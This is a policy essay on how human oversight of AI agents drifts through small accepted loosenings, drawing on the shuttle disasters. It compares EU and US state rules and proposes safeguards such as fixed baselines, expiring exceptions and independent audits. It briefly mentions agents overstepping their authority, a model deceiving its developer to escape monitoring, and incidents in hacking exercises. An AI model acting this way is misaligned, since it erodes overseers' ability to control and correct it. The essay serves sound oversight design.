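Human control over AI agents, unlike the Space Shuttle, has no design specification. Even after 20 years of exceptions, anyone could compare a damaged orbiter with the rule against shedding debris. People can write a similar rule for one kind of agent action, such as accessing outside systems, but nobody has specified how many of a company's decisions people should make or how many staff must still be able to do the work without AI.

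The harm may also be too spread out for anyone to add up. A burned O-ring endangered seven people whom the managers knew by name, but an agent that slightly oversteps its authority may harm a stranger who never learns of it. Each time a company hands another human decision to an agent, the loss of control may be too small to measure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes and that does not lead to a single defining event. An overseer responsible for one company could find every step there acceptable even if the total across thousands of companies was not.

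In both shuttle cases, the drift ended in an accident that nobody could dismiss. Launches stopped, and investigators with legal powers spent months reconstructing how the accepted limits had shifted. A gradual loss of human control over AI agents might never produce an accident like that. If one did eventually prompt an inquiry, the people who could have taken the work back from the agents might already have lost the skill or authority to do so.

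## Safeguards for bodies that oversee AI

Safeguards against drift have to work before an accident exposes it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have adopted a few, aimed mostly at AI developers rather than the bodies that oversee them. Researchers have proposed stronger ones.

### When a developer loosens a threshold

The EU and three US states now have rules for this situation. All of these rules let developers set their own thresholds and loosen them without permission.

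Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk, justify them, and apply them with a safety margin, according to the safety rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that updates its framework must record how and why in a changelog. The Code is optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, for example by recalling a model, was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

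California's SB 53 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so a developer could make many changes that each seem too small to count.

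New York's legislature adopted the same 30-day rule in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The main difference, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is that Illinois requires an annual independent audit and the other two states do not. California's bill once included audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

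| Rules | Start of framework duties | What a developer must do after loosening a threshold | Outside scrutiny of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2025, for companies that sign | Explain the change in a changelog | AI Office receives the full text within five business days |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | No audit |
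| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | No audit, but a new state office can require more reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Same as California | Annual independent audit |

The state laws let a developer loosen a threshold and explain the change up to a month later, when it may already have released a model under the new limit. None of the four sets of rules requires the explanation to include new evidence about the hazard or to state how far the threshold has moved since the first version.

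All three states can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework. But once a developer loosens a threshold, it only has to follow the looser framework. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its current framework. They could catch a missing justification, but a developer that had properly published ten small loosenings would pass.

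### What binds the overseer

These rules do little to stop the overseers' own standards from drifting. The EU Code requires "appropriate" risk tiers and safety margins, and the AI Office could come to accept weaker ones without any change to the text. The experts who chaired its drafting asked the Commission to review the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, but a review can loosen rules as well as tighten them. New York's office must publish annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029, covering incidents and suggesting changes to the law. Neither state requires its officials to disclose changes in how they judge developers.

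Some of the legal standards also depend on industry practice. Under the Code, frameworks should be "state-of-the-art", and the state laws refer to "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers drop a precaution, these standards could stop requiring it.

California made it harder for the scope of its AI law to shift unnoticed. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's technology department can now only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to adopt. New York requires its new office to compare each federal incident-reporting rule with the state act, rather than with the last federal rule it accepted. The office may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter,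 and it must withdraw that acceptance if this stops being true.

### Keeping the original limit on file

An overseer can prevent the last accepted case from becoming the standard by keeping the first version of each limit and reporting, at every revision, how far the limit has moved from it. Each notice would give the original, current and proposed limits in the same units. The EU changelog requirement comes closest to this, but a company can comply by describing only its latest change.

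A poorly chosen starting point can defeat the safeguard. If a state regulator started its file with the framework in force when its law took effect, the baseline would already include OpenAI's looser thresholds of April 2025. A change of units can also hide drift, as it did for the airliner's tail screw.

The Code also creates a risk by letting companies skip some outside evaluation when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If each newly accepted model could become the reference for the next, a long series of models could all qualify even if each was slightly riskier than the last.

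### Setting the criteria before the results

People who already know a test result can set the limit so that the result passes. To prevent this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading developers, recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they test anything.

The EU Code only partly prevents companies from loosening their risk criteria just before a release. It requires them to define their risk tiers in advance, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this stops them from adjusting their tolerance at the last minute. But a company can update its tiers, and it has until two weeks before a model goes on the market to confirm its framework, when it may already have most of its test results. An overseer could close this gap by judging each model against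 the criteria in force when testing began.

Criteria set in advance still fail if they are vague enough to fit any result, or if a developer trains its model on the test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on auditors' test material without consent. They also want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. This is sensible as long as the original criteria still apply to the original question.

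### Exceptions that expire

When an exception has an end date, the original rule returns without anyone having to argue for it. This makes it harder for one exception to become the baseline for the next.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower status when one of them changes materially. The EU Code requires a company to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons for releasing a model. If one of them occurs, the company must update its report, but the model does not automatically come off the market. The state laws contain no comparable expiry provision.

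Repeated renewals can easily weaken expiry dates on exceptions, as Lawrence Mulloy's flight-by-flight waivers of the O-ring launch constraint showed. A renewal should therefore require new evidence, and the form should show the total time under the exception as well as the extra time requested. A limit on the number of renewals would eventually force the overseer to enforce the rule or change it openly.

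### Proof from those who want to proceed

Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing AI systems in stages and requiring affirmative evidence of safety before each one, to keep the burden of proof from reversing as it did at NASA. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the system stays at its current stage. They also want developers to treat earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to imagine before each release how a plausible chain of decisions could lead to failure.

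The Code rightly requires companies that sign it to determine that the risks are acceptable before they proceed, but each company makes that determination itself.

This safeguard weakens when the standard of evidence falls, as it did when reviewers let past successes justify launching STS-113. Nobody can prove that an AI system carries no risk, so an overseer has to specify in advance how much evidence is enough. Otherwise, depending on how strict they are, reviewers could block every system or approve one based only on a slide presentation.

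### Separating the power to halt from the power to ship

A manager who would miss a deadline by stopping a release has a reason to find the evidence reassuring. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the authority to delay or halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship.

No major developer is known to have gone that far. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A company can satisfy the EU Code by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development, even if that executive cannot stop a release. Outside the companies, the Commission's recall power is the closest equivalent.

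NASA's independent technical authority had this kind of separation and lasted only a few years. Even where the power to delay formally survives, the people who hold it may lose the staff, information or confidence to use it. A record of how often they have delayed something, and whether managers tried to reverse the decision, would help an outsider tell whether they can use that power in practice.

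### Written answers to dissent

Leon Ray and John Miller warned in writing about the shuttle's booster joint, and investigators found no reply. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organizations record every safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it upward through a channel outside the management chain that is under pressure to proceed. This would counter structural secrecy, because senior officials would see the disagreement as well as the conclusion.

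An Illinois act requires large AI developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, send the person who reported a monthly update, and share reports with directors every quarter. But the report has to concern a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks a threshold has moved too far in small steps might not be able to point to either.

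Written answers to objections can turn into a standard paragraph thanking the objector. They are more useful if the person replying must state what evidence would change the decision, since others can later check whether it has appeared. Written answers would not have helped Rodney Rocha, who wrote his objection during Columbia's last flight but never sent it. Reviewers can reduce the risk that objections go unsent by asking each specialist for a written opinion before announcing their own.

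### Incident reports without blame

People stop reporting small anomalies if a report brings punishment or if nobody responds. Barkett and colleagues suggest a reporting system for AI modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is anonymous and no-fault. Such a system would preserve evidence that is otherwise lost as anomalies come to seem normal.

Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and near misses may be grounds for reassessing a framework. New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours, but only for a much narrower set of events. Most categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

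By that definition, the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking exercises and the false murder tip would probably not have been reportable, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the break-ins. The states have therefore started with a criterion much like "material impact", the loose rule that the oversight body in the earlier invented example reached only after several rounds of drift. A no-fault system would need to collect less serious events too, and it should protect people who admit mistakes without protecting a company that keeps ignoring the same mistake.

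### Outside investigators who publish

An overseer that relies on what a company tells it can drift along with the company. Barkett and colleagues point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

AI has no such body. METR's investigation of Anthropic relies on a short agreement with the company. Under the EU Code, a company must not retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Illinois will require developers to publish their audit reports, but the developers may decide what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety (DLA Piper, 2026).

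Redactions could slowly grow until the published report contains little. An accident investigation board starts work only after an accident, so it is poorly suited to gradual loss of control. A body that investigates AI would need another trigger, such as a threshold moving more than a fixed amount from its original value, and the power to choose some cases at random.

### Who pays the auditors and who lets them in

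Developers currently decide whether outside evaluators get access to private information, and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep that access. They propose standard contracts and want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason. Barkett and colleagues go further, calling for evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

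From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to all the material they reasonably need, although a developer may forbid them to copy it or take notes. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor could still hope to be hired again the next year.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and accept most of what the company tells them, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for the leading developers, auditors gather evidence directly over several months and can find gaps between policy and practice. That might cost $1 million or more. For the smallest company that Illinois will require to have an audit, $1 million is about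 0.2 percent of revenue. The top two levels would need continuous access, and Brundage and colleagues did not consider them feasible yet.

Money is therefore less of an obstacle than independence. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that audited only AI companies would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within 10 percent, but the chairs of the EU Code expected its strictest rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

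Barkett and colleagues say that evaluators should get their funding from sources other than the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues discuss several sources, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers, but recommend only more research, because there is little evidence about which works best. They think insurers have good reasons to measure risk accurately. But in the shipping accidents that Rasmussen studied, competition had made marine insurers ineffective as a check.

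A levy on developers looks more promising. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers the cost of administering their laws, and legislators could extend those charges to pay auditors assigned by the state. The auditors would then depend on the state, which might also want the industry to grow, but they would no longer have to please each company they audit.

Auditors' standards could also drift. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues report that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI, so whatever the first auditors accept may become standard practice. The proposal therefore includes a body to inspect and discipline auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron's collapse. Several contributors work for organizations that assess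 AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, but this part of the plan would make their work harder.

### Could the safeguards do harm?

A system that makes limits hard to loosen can preserve limits that were wrong from the start. A fixed reference does not cause this by itself, because it records changes without preventing them. For example, regulators could have kept the first limit for twin-engine airliners on file and still extended it. However, requiring evidence before a limit is loosened will delay some harmless uses of AI.

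Developers may also respond by promising less. If a company can be fined for breaking its framework and has to defend every loosening, its safest legal strategy is to start with a weak or vague framework. An overseer can counter this only by judging the first version as well as later changes. It should also review every limit on a fixed schedule, including those nobody complains about. The Code's yearly assessment of each framework helps, although the company carries it out.

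A harder objection is that people can complete every procedure without changing any decision. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that more rules are unlikely to be enough, since normalization happens among people who follow the rules, but many of their recommendations are rules. The Challenger launch went through four levels of review, and extra forms would not have helped if reviewers had filled them in with the same beliefs.

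An overseer can test whether its procedures have any effect by looking at its refusals. If about one request in ten deserves refusal, the chance that 40 independent requests in a row all deserve approval is 0.9^40, or 1.5 percent. A run of 40 approvals might mean that companies withdraw bad requests early, which the overseer can check, or that approval has become automatic. A more direct test is to slip in an invented request with a serious flaw and see whether anyone objects.

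### A request to relax human approval

Suppose a company uses AI agents to change the software on its live systems, and an independent body has to approve any change to the agents' rules. At first, an engineer had to approve every software change the agents made. The body later exempted changes shorter than 10 lines, then those shorter than 50. The company now asks it to exempt everything under 100 lines.

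| Rule | Share of changes that need approval | Fall since the previous rule | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | – | – |
| Exempt under 10 lines | 80% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Exempt under 50 lines | 55% | 25 points | 45 points |
| Proposed: exempt under 100 lines | 40% | 15 points | 60 points |

The company correctly calls this the smallest step so far. Because the oversight body keeps the original rule on file, the first page of the request must also state that, if it is granted, engineers would approve only 40 percent of changes.

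The company has good reason to ask the oversight body to let changes of 50 to 99 lines go unchecked. Its agents make 1,000 changes a day, and 150 of them are this long. Checking each one takes ten minutes, which adds up to 25 hours a day, the work of about three engineers. As evidence, the company points out that shorter changes, which nobody checks, have caused no serious failure in six months. The body replies that longer changes may fail differently, and that the company has to show they are safe.

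Before looking at any results, the body writes down that the company must show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the longer changes contain a serious fault. By the rule of three, the company could meet this criterion if about 3,000 of these changes were checked and none had a serious fault, which would take 20 days. The body also plants 40 faulty changes in the queue to find out how carefully the engineers check.

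The engineers find two real faults in 3,000 changes, and 30 of the 40 planted ones. Two real faults give a 95 percent upper limit of about 6.3 in 3,000. Since the engineers seem to miss a quarter of faults, the body raises this limit to 8.4, or about 1 in 360 changes, and the request fails the criterion. A manager argues that two faults in 3,000 changes is an excellent record, which might have persuaded the body if it had not already set the criterion.

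One engineer then reports, under the no-fault rule, that she had been approving changes without reading them when the queue was long. This helps explain the missed faults, and the company gives reviewers fewer changes per shift instead of disciplining her. A staff member of the body objects that the body never tested the existing exemption for changes under 50 lines in this way. The chair has to answer in writing, cannot find any such test in the file, and orders one. Until the test is finished, the body's technical lead uses her power to halt unapproved changes to the parts of the system that control customers' accounts, and the company's head of product cannot overrule her.

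The company then makes a narrower request, to exempt changes under 100 lines in an internal document-formatting tool. The company chose this category after seeing the results, so the oversight body gives no weight to the lack of faults there. The body grants the request because a mistake in that tool cannot reach customers and anyone can undo it within minutes. The exemption lowers the share of changes that need approval from 55 to 52 percent, not counting the temporary halt.

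An outside investigator, paid from a levy on all such companies, reviews the file and publishes the criterion, the test results, the objection and the total fall of 48 points since the start. The exemption ends after 90 days, or sooner if the company switches to a new model. If the company does nothing, engineers go back to approving those changes.
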